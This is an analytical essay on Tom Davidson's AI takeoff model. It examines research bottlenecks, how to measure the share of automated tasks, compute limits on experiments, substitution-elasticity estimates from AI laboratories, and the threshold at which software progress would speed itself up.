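Bottlenecks also change which feedback loop does most of the work. Suppose AI performs 20% of research tasks, does 1,000 times as much on each as people do on theirs, and takes over another ten percentage points of the tasks each year. Human effort grows at 25% and effective compute at 100%. Growth in research input then comes from three sources:

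| Source of growth in research input | Simple mixed form | With ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More human researchers | 20 points | 25 points |
| More AI labour on tasks already automated | 20 points | 1 point |
| Automation of further tasks | 69 points | 36 points |
| Total growth rate | 109% | 62% |

When the tasks people still do are a bottleneck, extra AI labour on the automated tasks adds almost nothing, because those tasks already have far more labour than they need. The gain comes from automating more tasks. Faster chips and algorithms still help, mainly by making the next training run large enough to do that.

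The weighted average of growth rates given earlier holds f fixed, so it leaves out the last source. Davidson's crossover estimates of 0.25 and 0.35 also leave it out. Including it would make AI overtake rising human effort sooner, particularly if takeoff is fast.

The speed of automation also explains why past automation didn't cause explosive growth, even if machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did in 1700. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies output at least tenfold. A tenfold increase over 300 years is growth of less than 1% a year, but over ten years it is 23% a year.

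### The settings and their weak points

Davidson gets the figure of 1.6 million researchers by multiplying the world's population by the 0.02% of world output that goes to software research. He admits that the result is 10 to 100 times too high, because researchers earn much more than the average person and their work needs more equipment. His other guess, 20,000, is 80 times lower. He thinks the error matters little, because the size of the training run nearly always determines when AI takes over a task.

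This is right for the version with bottlenecks. At an f of 0.5, with AI already doing 1,000 times as much per task, cutting the estimated number of people 80-fold raises AI's boost to research by only about 6%. In the simple mixed form, the same correction would raise the boost ninefold, so a forecaster working by hand with that formula needs a more accurate count of people.

Davidson also assumes that an AGI gets about 60 times as much research done as a person from the same amount of thinking. He multiplies three guesses: 10 for thinking faster, 3 for working around the clock and 2 for better motivation. He leaves out a possible factor of 100 for making every copy as productive as the best worker, because researchers are already close to that level.

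The factor of 10 depends on the parallelisation penalty, λ. Davidson starts from a suggestion that AGI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and asks how much better one such AGI is than 1,000 people working in parallel. The answer is 1,000^(1−λ), which is 10 if λ is two thirds. The playground's λ of 0.7 would make the factor 8 and the total advantage 48-fold. Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 would make the factor 16 and the total 95-fold. Someone who changes λ should therefore change this setting as well.

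Davidson gives inconsistent figures for the share of the world's computing power that goes to AI systems researching software. The detailed chapter on automation says the share rises very quickly to about 10% after wake-up, while the summary puts the cap at about 20%. Doubling the share gives a one-off increase in research input. At an f of 0.25, the increase is 19% in the simple mixed form and less than 1% with bottlenecks and plentiful AI labour. The difference would matter more if AGI took little computing power to train and computing power to run it were scarce.

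The assumption that research tasks are easier to automate than the rest of the economy has a much larger effect. If AI can perform 40% of research tasks when it can perform 20% of economic ones, the upper limit on its boost to research is 4.6-fold instead of 1.95-fold. Davidson says that allowing for this possibility shortens the median takeoff from about four years to three. He also expects firms to adopt AI sooner in research than in customer-facing jobs, where they face more regulation and the public may distrust AI. That is a reason to expect faster adoption in research, but it doesn't show that AI needs less training for research than for other work.

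### Displaced researchers and new tasks

In the model, if AI takes over a fifth of the tasks, everyone who did them immediately starts on the remaining four fifths and is as productive there as the people already doing them. When a reader of the report asked about technological unemployment, Davidson agreed that this assumption is unrealistic.

However, Davidson thinks that assuming displaced workers move instantly to other tasks does little harm to the software forecast. The assumption fits tools such as GitHub Copilot, which speeds up one part of a programmer's job by suggesting code, so the programmer spends more time on the other parts. It fits poorly when AI replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving, but Davidson doesn't expect AI to completely replace any particular job in AI research, at least until late in the process. He would therefore expect a better treatment of displaced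 workers to have only a small effect on takeoff.

The bounds show how much is at stake if he is wrong. Suppose displaced researchers never find other work. AI that only matches them then adds nothing, instead of raising research input by 1/(1−f). With unlimited AI labour and a ρ of −0.5, the gain falls from 1/(1−f)³ to 1/(1−f)²:

| Share of tasks AI performs | Largest gain if people move instantly | Largest gain if they never move |
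|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.95× | 1.6× |
| 50% | 8× | 4× |
| 75% | 64× | 16× |

The true figure lies between the two columns, probably nearer the left one early on, when AI mostly speeds up parts of jobs. It may move toward the right one later, as the forum critic suggests, if the remaining tasks are harder and fewer people can switch to them. Davidson expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than it does in the simulations, partly because of delays in reassigning people and deploying AI.

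The model also uses a fixed list of tasks, although researchers may invent new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Davidson replies that the fuller formula already captures some of this. Importance shifts from tasks that AI performs in abundance to those left to people, much as health care and education have grown as a share of the economy while farming has shrunk. A new task can count as a new use of an existing task that people still do. He suggests anyone who expects many new tasks should make ρ more negative and raise the training requirement for AGI to cover them.

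The critic replies that the requirement would then depend on when AGI arrives. Researchers will have invented more new tasks if that takes 30 years than if it takes five, so a user would have to guess the model's answer before running it. This is a fair objection to using the model for long timelines, but the list of tasks has less time to change over a takeoff of three to five years.

The critic also objects to changing one setting at a time, as Davidson did in concluding that a wider gap slows takeoff but brings AGI forward. Whatever makes later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for plentiful AI labour to compensate for scarce human labour. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of using more computation at run time in place of training, takeoff was slower and AGI also arrived later. With that ρ, unlimited AI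 labour on half the tasks raises research input only 3.5-fold.

### Why the automated share is hard to measure

Starting the simulation from the present requires a current value of f. Davidson sets only upper limits, which date from 2023. He discards any combination of settings that implies AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks or 5% of those in research and development. He could check the limit for the economy against revenue, since automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year and valuations of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion. Revenue can't supply a figure for research, because a laboratory that uses its own AI doesn't buy the work on a market.

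AI companies' figures about their own use of AI don't measure f, and neither do independent studies of how much AI speeds up researchers. One such figure is the share of code that AI writes. Suppose writing code accounted for 30% of the pay in software research in 2020 and AI now writes 80% of the code. If AI has replaced 80% of the human work of writing code, f is 0.24. If people still have to explain each piece of work and check the result, f is lower. It could even be close to zero if programmers write as much code as before and the AI's 80% is extra code that nobody would have paid a person to write.

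Counting the projects that AI leads raises a similar problem. A project that AI leads may still need a person to choose the question or notice a flawed experiment, and with a ρ of −0.5 those few tasks can determine how fast the project goes. AI may also perform many tasks alone in a project that a person leads. The count also depends on who rates the projects and on whether a week-long project counts as much as a year-long one.

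A measured speed-up comes closer, because the bounds can also be used in reverse to find a range for f. If AI multiplies total research input by S and ρ is −0.5, f lies between 1 − 1/S^(1/3), its value if AI labour is unlimited, and 1 − 1/S, its value if AI only just matches people on its tasks.

| Research input with AI, compared with the same people without it | Lowest f | Highest f |
|---|---|---|
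| 1.2 times | 6% | 17% |
| 2 times | 21% | 50% |
| 4 times | 37% | 75% |
| 10 times | 54% | 90% |

Even an exact measurement of S would therefore leave a wide range of possible values for f, and the range would be even wider if ρ is uncertain. A trial that times people on selected assignments doesn't measure S. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, a trial of coding alone would show an enormous speed-up, but researchers who spread the saved time over their other work would get only 1.4 times as much done.

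Faster software progress doesn't directly measure S either. With a λ of 0.7, doubling the rate of progress requires 2.7 times as much research input, which puts f between 28% and 63%. That calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, but laboratories may have hired more people or run more experiments over the same period.

The weights in f come from 2020 pay, but automation changes what tasks are worth. Suppose f is 50% and AI does 1,000 times as much work on each automated task as people do on each of theirs. Plentiful work is cheap, so with a ρ of −0.5, AI's tasks would account for only about 3% of the current value of research. Someone surveying laboratory spending could then conclude that AI hardly matters, even though research input would be 7.5 times what the same people could achieve alone.

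To measure f directly, someone would have to list the tasks that software researchers did in 2020, weight each by how much researchers were paid to do it, and test which ones AI could take over within a year if a laboratory made that a priority. Looking only at current use would leave out tasks that AI could do but laboratories haven't yet given it.

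## Allowing for the computing power that experiments need

AI systems that could do all the thinking in software research would still have to test their ideas. Researchers do this by training networks with and without a new method and comparing the results. Every such experiment uses chips, and a laboratory that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips.

Better algorithms only partly solve this problem. If software efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, but it may not be able to run twice as many useful experiments. Suppose it is preparing a training run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP and tests each idea at a hundredth of that scale. Each test takes 10²⁴ FLOP however good the algorithms are, so better algorithms improve the test networks and the final one but don't let the laboratory run more tests. If it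 instead tests ideas on networks with a fixed level of ability, doubling software efficiency halves the FLOP each test takes, and the laboratory can run twice as many.

### A fixed fraction of the tasks

Davidson writes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the Full Takeoff Model assigns a constant fraction of software research tasks to physical compute. AI never takes over these tasks, and better algorithms don't make the chips better at them. He leaves this fraction out of the report's simplified equations, including the mixed form I = L^(1−f) × C^f.

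His equation for chip research has a similar term. There, physical capital such as testing equipment does a fixed 30% of the tasks, while people and AI systems share the other 70%. The same structure for software would be:

**I = E^s × T^(1−s)**

E is experiment compute in physical FLOP, s is the fraction of tasks that this compute does, and T is the combined thinking of people and AI systems, which the mixed form already calculates.

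The extra term changes little while the supply of chips is growing quickly. When AI does a quarter of the thinking, T grows at about 44% a year in the earlier example. In Davidson's forecast, physical computation grows at about 60% a year (the 92% growth in effective compute minus the 31% from software). If s is 0.3, as in chip research, total research input grows at 49% a year (0.3 × 60% plus 0.7 × 44%), slightly faster than the 44% without the term. With no new chips for experiments, it would grow at 31%.

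The term matters much more near the end of takeoff, when AI labour grows far faster than the supply of chips. By then, software efficiency takes ten weeks to double in the median simulation, and the supply of physical computation grows by only 12% in that time.

The report is inconsistent about whether the simulation includes this limit. According to a footnote about the speed of software progress after AGI, the simulation "omits bottlenecks from computational experiments". Another footnote leaves open whether running experiments counts as one of the research tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labour and effective compute as inputs to software research, but does not list physical compute for experiments separately. The report still has placeholders for unwritten appendices, so these passages may describe different versions of the model. If the simulation omits the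 limit, its fastest doubling times are too short.

Anyone who relies on the results for late takeoff therefore needs to check the settings for the fraction of tasks that physical compute does and for the ρ that applies to them. The public code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, reads its settings from a separate spreadsheet and can rerun the simulation with one setting at its aggressive, best-guess or conservative value. Comparing these runs shows how much a forecast depends on experiments.

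### What happens when only labour grows

When a CES function combines experiment compute with thinking, a negative ρ limits what extra labour can achieve on a fixed supply of chips:

**I = [s × E^ρ + (1−s) × T^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Suppose s is one half, ρ is −0.5, and E and T both start at 1. If research labour (T) increases 100-fold while E stays fixed, the labour term becomes 100^(−0.5) = 0.1. The average of 1 and 0.1 is 0.55, and 0.55^(−2) is about 3.3, so 100 times as much labour produces about 3.3 times as much research.

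| Research labour | ρ = 0 (inputs multiply) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −4 (hardly any substitution) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.3× | 1.2× |
| 100 times | 10× | 6.0× | 3.3× | 1.2× |
| 1,000 times | 32× | 10.4× | 3.8× | 1.2× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32× | 4× | 1.2× |

If the two inputs hardly substitute for each other, a tenfold increase in labour can add little to output. With a ρ of −0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 times as much labour adds only 14%. Doubling the number of chips after that increase would add 95%.

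These are gains in research input, before the parallelisation penalty.

The highest output that unlimited labour can produce also depends heavily on s:

| Fraction of tasks done by physical compute | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000× | 100× | 10× |
| 30% | 411× | 11× | 3.3× |
| 50% | 32× | 4× | 2× |
| 60% | 13× | 2.8× | 1.7× |

The limit can depend as much on s as on ρ, although people who argue about compute bottlenecks mostly argue about ρ. With ρ at −0.5, lowering s from 50% to 10% raises the limit as much as keeping s at 50% and raising ρ to about −0.15.

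### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Davidson set out both sides of the argument in a 2025 note for Forethought, which he calls rough research. The sceptics accept that AI researchers could remove a lot of waste from experiments, but argue that additional researchers would then contribute little. They also argue that ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments, and progress on a fixed stock of chips slows down.

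Researchers at Epoch, whom Davidson quotes, made this argument using an estimate for American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Oberfield and Raval measured the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. Since ρ = 1 − 1/σ, their estimate of 0.7 gives a ρ of −0.43. With equal shares, unlimited labour could then make research only five times as fast. Epoch's researchers concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient, but Davidson could not work out how they arrived at that figure.

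He had heard of estimates of ρ for the wider economy from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal shares, software progress could reach at most about 2 times today's speed if ρ is −1.2, and about 100 times if ρ is −0.15. He gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research.

The estimates from manufacturing may not apply to automated research. Economists typically observe ratios of labour to capital that vary by about a factor of two, while automated research could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. The estimates also measure only the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could be smarter and faster as well. A survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo gives weak evidence of how large this effect could be, because it covered only eight AI researchers. Their median guess was that raising every employee from the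 level of the median employee to that of the best would make progress six times as fast.

Substitution may also get easier with time. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms are stuck with their existing methods in the short run but eventually invent new ones that use more of whatever is plentiful. That would explain why estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, while a factory would need years.

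The researchers could save compute by testing ideas on smaller networks, designing better experiments, stopping unpromising runs early and making every layer of the software run faster. In the example with a ρ of −0.5, a thousand times more labour raises output only 3.8-fold. If the researchers also learn to get the same information from a tenth of the compute, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments, and output rises 33-fold. A sceptic can reply that such savings run out.

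How much they help depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, more efficient algorithms don't help, for the reason given at the start of this section. Davidson answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which has sharply reduced the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run.

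This is good evidence against the view that progress depends almost entirely on near-frontier experiments. It doesn't rule out a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers was growing quickly, which may have made up for part of the shortage. Small experiments can also mislead. For example, a laboratory that compared transformers with LSTMs only at a small scale would have greatly underestimated the transformer's advantage. Researchers can extrapolate how such an advantage grows with scale, but only if they run experiments at several sizes.

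Davidson bases his own range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, mainly on what maximum speed-up he finds believable. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. These are judgements, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he allows that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. The range also depends on his assumption that s is 0.5. If s is 0.3, even a ρ of −0.5 allows a maximum speed-up of at least tenfold.

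He also argues that the choice between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 makes little difference until AI labour is roughly 100,000 times human labour. In the table above, the results seem to diverge earlier. At 1,000 times as much labour, a ρ of 0 already gives three times as much research as a ρ of −0.2, and at 100,000 times it gives 16 times as much.

Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software progress alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. He calls these numbers very tentative.

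### Estimates from AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff, so laboratories should have moved strongly towards compute if they can easily substitute it for staff. If they can't, the ratio of compute to staff should have changed less than the relative price.

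They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and wages from financial statements, job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each laboratory was probably using. They estimated how compute per employee changed with the price of labour relative to compute, allowing for permanent differences between the companies.

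With research compute measured in FLOP, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This is equivalent to a ρ of 0.61, so extra labour could raise output without limit. In a second equation, research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

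The results differ because FLOPs became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment at 1% of that run's size then costs a hundred times as much as before. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were using it as a good substitute for staff. But if the cost of experiments was rising faster than the cost of staff, the same spending suggests that laboratories had no good alternative to experiments.

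Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with compute in FLOP | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

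They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this estimate of σ is 0.89, which is below 1, while their main estimate is above 1. The new calculation counts better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute. This makes the price fall much faster, so the observed shift towards compute looks like a weaker response to price. A σ of 0.89 means a ρ of −0.12, which is inside Davidson's range, and with equal shares it limits the speed-up to roughly 300-fold. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could also be 1, in which case there would be no limit.

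The estimates for near-frontier experiments have a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no record of each laboratory's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same at every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Once the equation accounts for training compute, relative prices can then explain only the number of staff, so an estimate near zero means that headcount hardly responded to relative wages. The reason could be that researchers and experiments are strong complements, or that laboratories were hiring as fast as they could throughout a boom. In a reply to a reader, Whitfill agreed that the costs of expanding quickly could bias the estimate.

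The paper also gives a reason to doubt the σ of 2.58. If the equation with compute in FLOP were right, adding training compute to it shouldn't change the result, but the result changes drastically. However, errors in the training compute figures could produce the same change, because the research compute figures are a fixed fraction of them.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The one-third assumption comes from a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. One company's ratio in one year can't show how the split has changed over time. The categories also overlap, because researchers may learn as much from a large abandoned training run as from an experiment.

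If the ratio is right, a laboratory could get up to four times as much experiment compute by moving chips from final training runs to experiments. With a ρ of −0.5 and a thousand times more labour, a fourfold increase would raise research output from 3.8 times its starting level to 14 times. The laboratory could do this only once, and it would have to stop training new models to get the full gain.

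Spending figures also give a rough value for s, because a company that spends efficiently divides its spending between inputs according to how much each contributes. According to other figures from The Information, cited by Whitfill, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute 59% of the total. With a ρ of −0.2, unlimited labour could then raise output at most 14-fold, less than half of Davidson's 32-fold. But the salary figure may leave out stock and other pay. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40% of total pay at these companies, which would reduce compute's share to 36% and, with the same ρ, raise the limit to almost 160-fold, about eleven times higher.

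### How later models treat experiments

Davidson and Houlden multiplied research labour by a fixed amount of experiment compute, which is the same as setting ρ to 0. In a note for Forethought, Davidson says that 0 is probably a bit too high.

Their simulation starts at full automation, so the fixed stock of chips affects it from the first day. In terms of AI labour, the Full Takeoff Model starts decades of computing growth earlier, when people do nearly all the research, and its supply of chips grows over time. A fixed fraction is easier to defend in that model, at least until the last year or two before full automation. Anyone who extends the 2023 model beyond AGI needs to examine the fraction and ρ much more carefully.

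*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) divides compute further, into chips that run experiments and chips that run AI researchers. It also includes human labour, training compute and data as other possible bottlenecks. A shortage of any of them can weaken the effect of more capable AI on further progress. The Full Takeoff Model does not include data as a separate input, so a simulation with plentiful experiment compute could still fail to account for a shortage of data.

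Research from 2026 has not settled how strong the experiment bottleneck is. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out experiment compute, so his results apply only to AI labour replacing human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence mixed. It concludes from the limited data that software could not drive an intelligence explosion by itself if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. It adds that nobody yet knows whether they do. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of staff from that of compute by varying how much compute researchers have.

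## Testing whether software progress would speed itself up

When AI systems do all the thinking in software research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms again. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last. For this reason, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* disputes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Progress speeds up only if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Davidson calls this case a software singularity, and the opposite case, in which progress slows down, a software fizzle.

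### The threshold

The test holds the stock of chips fixed and leaves human researchers out. The model's update rule then gives the answer in four steps:

1. Research input, I, is proportional to software efficiency, A, because efficiency determines how many AI researchers the chips can run.
2. Each year's research adds I^λ to the running total, R, so the addition is proportional to A^λ.
3. A is proportional to R^r, so the addition is also proportional to R^(r×λ).
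4. Dividing by R gives the growth rate of the running total, which is proportional to R^(r×λ − 1).

Software efficiency grows r times as fast as the running total of research. Both growth rates rise as research accumulates if r × λ is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay constant if it is exactly 1.

Davidson explains this with an example in which 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the running total of research work. If λ is 1 and r is 1.25, software becomes 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months. If r is 0.8 instead, the chips can run about 1,740 AGIs, and the same work takes nearly 14 months.

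The rule for software efficiency itself is:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(1/r − λ)**

With a λ of 1, it gives:

| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 times the first | no limit |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 times the first | 7.7 times the first |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 times the first | 2.9 times the first |

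The last column gives the sum of all the doubling times. At an r of 1.25, they are 1, 0.87, 0.76 and so on, which add up to about 7.7. If the first doubling took a month, software efficiency would become infinite in less than eight months. In practice, a ceiling prevents this by lowering r until progress slows.

Davidson's 1.25 is in effect an estimate of r × λ, so it can be compared directly with 1. If a user sets λ to 0.7 but leaves r at 1.25, the product is 0.875, and software progress on fixed hardware slows down in the simulation. Raising r to 1.79 keeps the product at 1.25. Each doubling then takes 9% less time than the last, instead of 13% less, and the whole series of doublings takes 11 times as long as the first.

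Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold but warns that an r above 1 for computer vision or reinforcement learning doesn't show that the feedback loop would accelerate. The loop depends on how much compute AI systems need to run, but the computer vision estimates measure how much compute they need to train, and the reinforcement learning estimates measure how much practice they need.

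### How experiments raise the bar

If experiment compute does a fixed share, s, of the research and nobody adds chips, doubling AI labour no longer doubles research input. It multiplies it by 2^(1−s), and the condition for acceleration becomes:

**r × λ × (1 − s) > 1**

If experiments do half the work, r × λ must exceed 2. The table gives the ratio between successive doubling times with a λ of 1:

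| r | Experiments do none of the work | Experiments do 30% | Experiments do 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.46 | 1.68 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Davidson's central estimate therefore passes the test only if experiments account for less than 20% of research input. At 30%, the share he gives to physical capital in chip research, software progress would slow down instead of accelerating. His original estimate of 2.5, which he later halved, passes even at 50%.

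Assuming a fixed share is also optimistic. If AI labour substitutes poorly for experiments, extra labour matters less as labour becomes plentiful, so progress could pass the test at first and fail it later.

The threshold for a published estimate depends on whether the estimate already includes this correction. The r that Davidson and Houlden use does include it, so the threshold for their median of 1.2 is 1.

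### How long the first doubling would take

The threshold determines whether doublings get faster. Their initial speed depends on how much work the first doubling needs and how many AI researchers there are to do it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson roughly estimates this speed for when AGI arrives.

He assumes that the doubling needs 4 million researcher-years, 100 times the work that 20,000 people were doing every two years.

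To estimate the number of AI researchers, he assumes a four-month training run of 10³² 2020-FLOP. Its chips supply about 10²⁵ 2020-FLOP per second, and a tenth of them go to software research. If each AGI takes 10¹⁶ 2020-FLOP per second to run, that tenth can run about 100 million AGIs. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks.

The report says "~1 months", and the surrounding text doesn't explain the difference. Davidson adds that an estimate ten times more aggressive would give a couple of weeks, but a tenth of the correct figure is a day and a half. He also tells readers not to trust the exact numbers, and the result changes much more when the assumptions do:

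| Change to the calculation | Time for the first doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 15 days |
| Let the number of AI researchers grow as software improves (r = 1.25) | 10 days |
| Reach AGI after 10 years of growing research instead of 20 | 1.5 days |
| Apply a parallelisation penalty of 0.7 | 7 weeks |
| Use the simulation's 1.6 million human researchers instead of 20,000 | 3.2 years |
| Make each AGI 60 times as productive as a person | 6 hours |
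| Use the model's best guesses for AGI: 10³⁶ to train and 10¹⁷ per second to run | 21 minutes |

With the penalty, the 100 million AI researchers work only about 390 times as fast as the original 20,000 people, instead of 5,000 times. The penalty also applies to human research before AGI, so the running total grows 25-fold instead of 100-fold, which offsets part of the loss.

The figure of 3.2 years uses a headcount that Davidson considers 10 to 100 times too high. The figure of 21 minutes is implausible because few useful training experiments finish in that time. Davidson chose a low training requirement to be conservative, which keeps the answer in the range of weeks. His runtime requirement of 10¹⁶ is a tenth of the model's best guess, which shortens the answer. With his best guesses, labour is so plentiful that the calculation no longer indicates the pace of research, which would depend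 on experiments and on steps that have to happen in order.

### What the threshold leaves open

An r above 1 means only that each doubling is somewhat quicker than the last. At an r of 1.25 with no penalty, the doubling time halves after five doublings, or a 32-fold improvement. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, halving it would take 20 doublings, or a millionfold improvement, and by then the approaching ceiling would already have slowed progress. If λ is 1, no finite r makes each doubling take half as long as the one before. Davidson therefore warns that a software singularity would speed up takeoff but would not guarantee that takeoff is fast.

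*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. It can exceed 1 before anyone can see progress accelerate. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, because more productive research speeds up progress without changing the number.

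Most of the takeoff that Davidson forecasts also happens before AI does all the research. If AI does a fixed fraction f of the tasks and the number of people stays constant, the condition in the simple mixed form is r × λ × f > 1. If r × λ is 1.25, this holds only once AI does more than 80% of the tasks. Before then, progress can accelerate only through automating more tasks, hiring more people or adding chips.

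Progress can still be very fast for a while below the threshold. If the first doubling takes two weeks, ten doublings take about a year when r is 0.8 and 12 weeks when r is 1.25. Either would be a thousandfold improvement, at a much faster pace than any yet measured. Davidson reports that in his simulations, software is almost always doubling in under six months by the time AGI arrives, even in runs without a software singularity.

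Growing hardware can sustain a high pace too. With an r × λ of 0.8 and a stock of chips growing at 60% a year, software growth settles at 240% a year, doubling every three and a half months. The general formula, if experiments do none of the work, is:

**growth rate of software = growth rate of chips × (r × λ) ÷ (1 − r × λ)**

With a product of 0.5, software would grow at 60%, the same rate as the chips. The threshold therefore matters most for whether software could accelerate if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson is mainly concerned with the period just after AGI, when a software singularity could raise capabilities by many orders of magnitude within months. A developer with a small lead could then gain a very large advantage before anyone had time to build new chips.

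### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how much progress such a feedback loop would produce before it stopped. Their simulation starts at full automation with a fixed stock of chips, and assumes that nobody pauses the work to check safety or understand the results. It also assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years.

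Each run draws four numbers:

| Setting | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial increase in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r, including the penalty and the researchers' share | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the response of progress to extra AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial increase is based mostly on opinion. Five AI researchers guessed that full automation would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of five. Davidson and Houlden convert this mean to ten times for software, assuming that software accounts for half of all progress. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the figure for software came to 28 times. A simple economic formula gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median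 because weaker AI systems will probably have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

They report the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent pace, including the contribution from growing computing power:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT and three more to get from there to OpenAI's o3. Since software accounts for half of overall progress, achieving three years of overall progress through software alone requires as much software improvement as normally happens in six years.

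Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60%. That figure comes from their range for r. They spread their probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts 58% of it above 1. If fixed experiment compute halves r instead of cutting it by a quarter, the median falls to about 0.8 and the chance of acceleration to about 40%.

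The published unit conversions are inconsistent. Ten years of overall progress is 20 years of software progress, or 80 doublings at the paper's rate of one every three months. But the paper converts the distance to the ceiling at four doublings a year, which puts even the farthest ceiling at 64 and would make an 18% chance of reaching 80 impossible. Elsewhere, Davidson and Houlden treat a ceiling ten years away as leaving room for ten years of overall progress, which requires eight doublings a year. With that conversion, the median ceiling is 88 doublings away instead of 44, and the median settings give about 35 doublings in the first year instead of 26. It is worth checking which conversion the code uses before building on these results.

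Two variants barely change the conclusions. In one, developers have to train each new AI model from scratch, so as progress accelerates they use some of the software gains to shorten training. This changes the probabilities by at most two percentage points. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually before fully automating it.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast is less extreme than some others. They roughly estimate that it gives about a 20% chance of progress faster than the median forecast in the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly automate AI research. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The forecast could be too cautious because computing power would probably keep growing, or too aggressive because people might pause the process or because generating enough good data might take a lot of computation.

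### When several kinds of research reinforce each other

AI can also do hardware research, so the combined feedback loop can pass the threshold even if software alone doesn't. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) derives a general condition for linked research sectors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies that condition to software, training compute, data, experiment compute and the computing power that runs AI.

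The method uses a table to show how these quantities affect one another. Each entry gives the percentage by which one quantity's yearly increase rises when the stock of another rises by 1%. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, including those that pass through several sectors. If it exceeds 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

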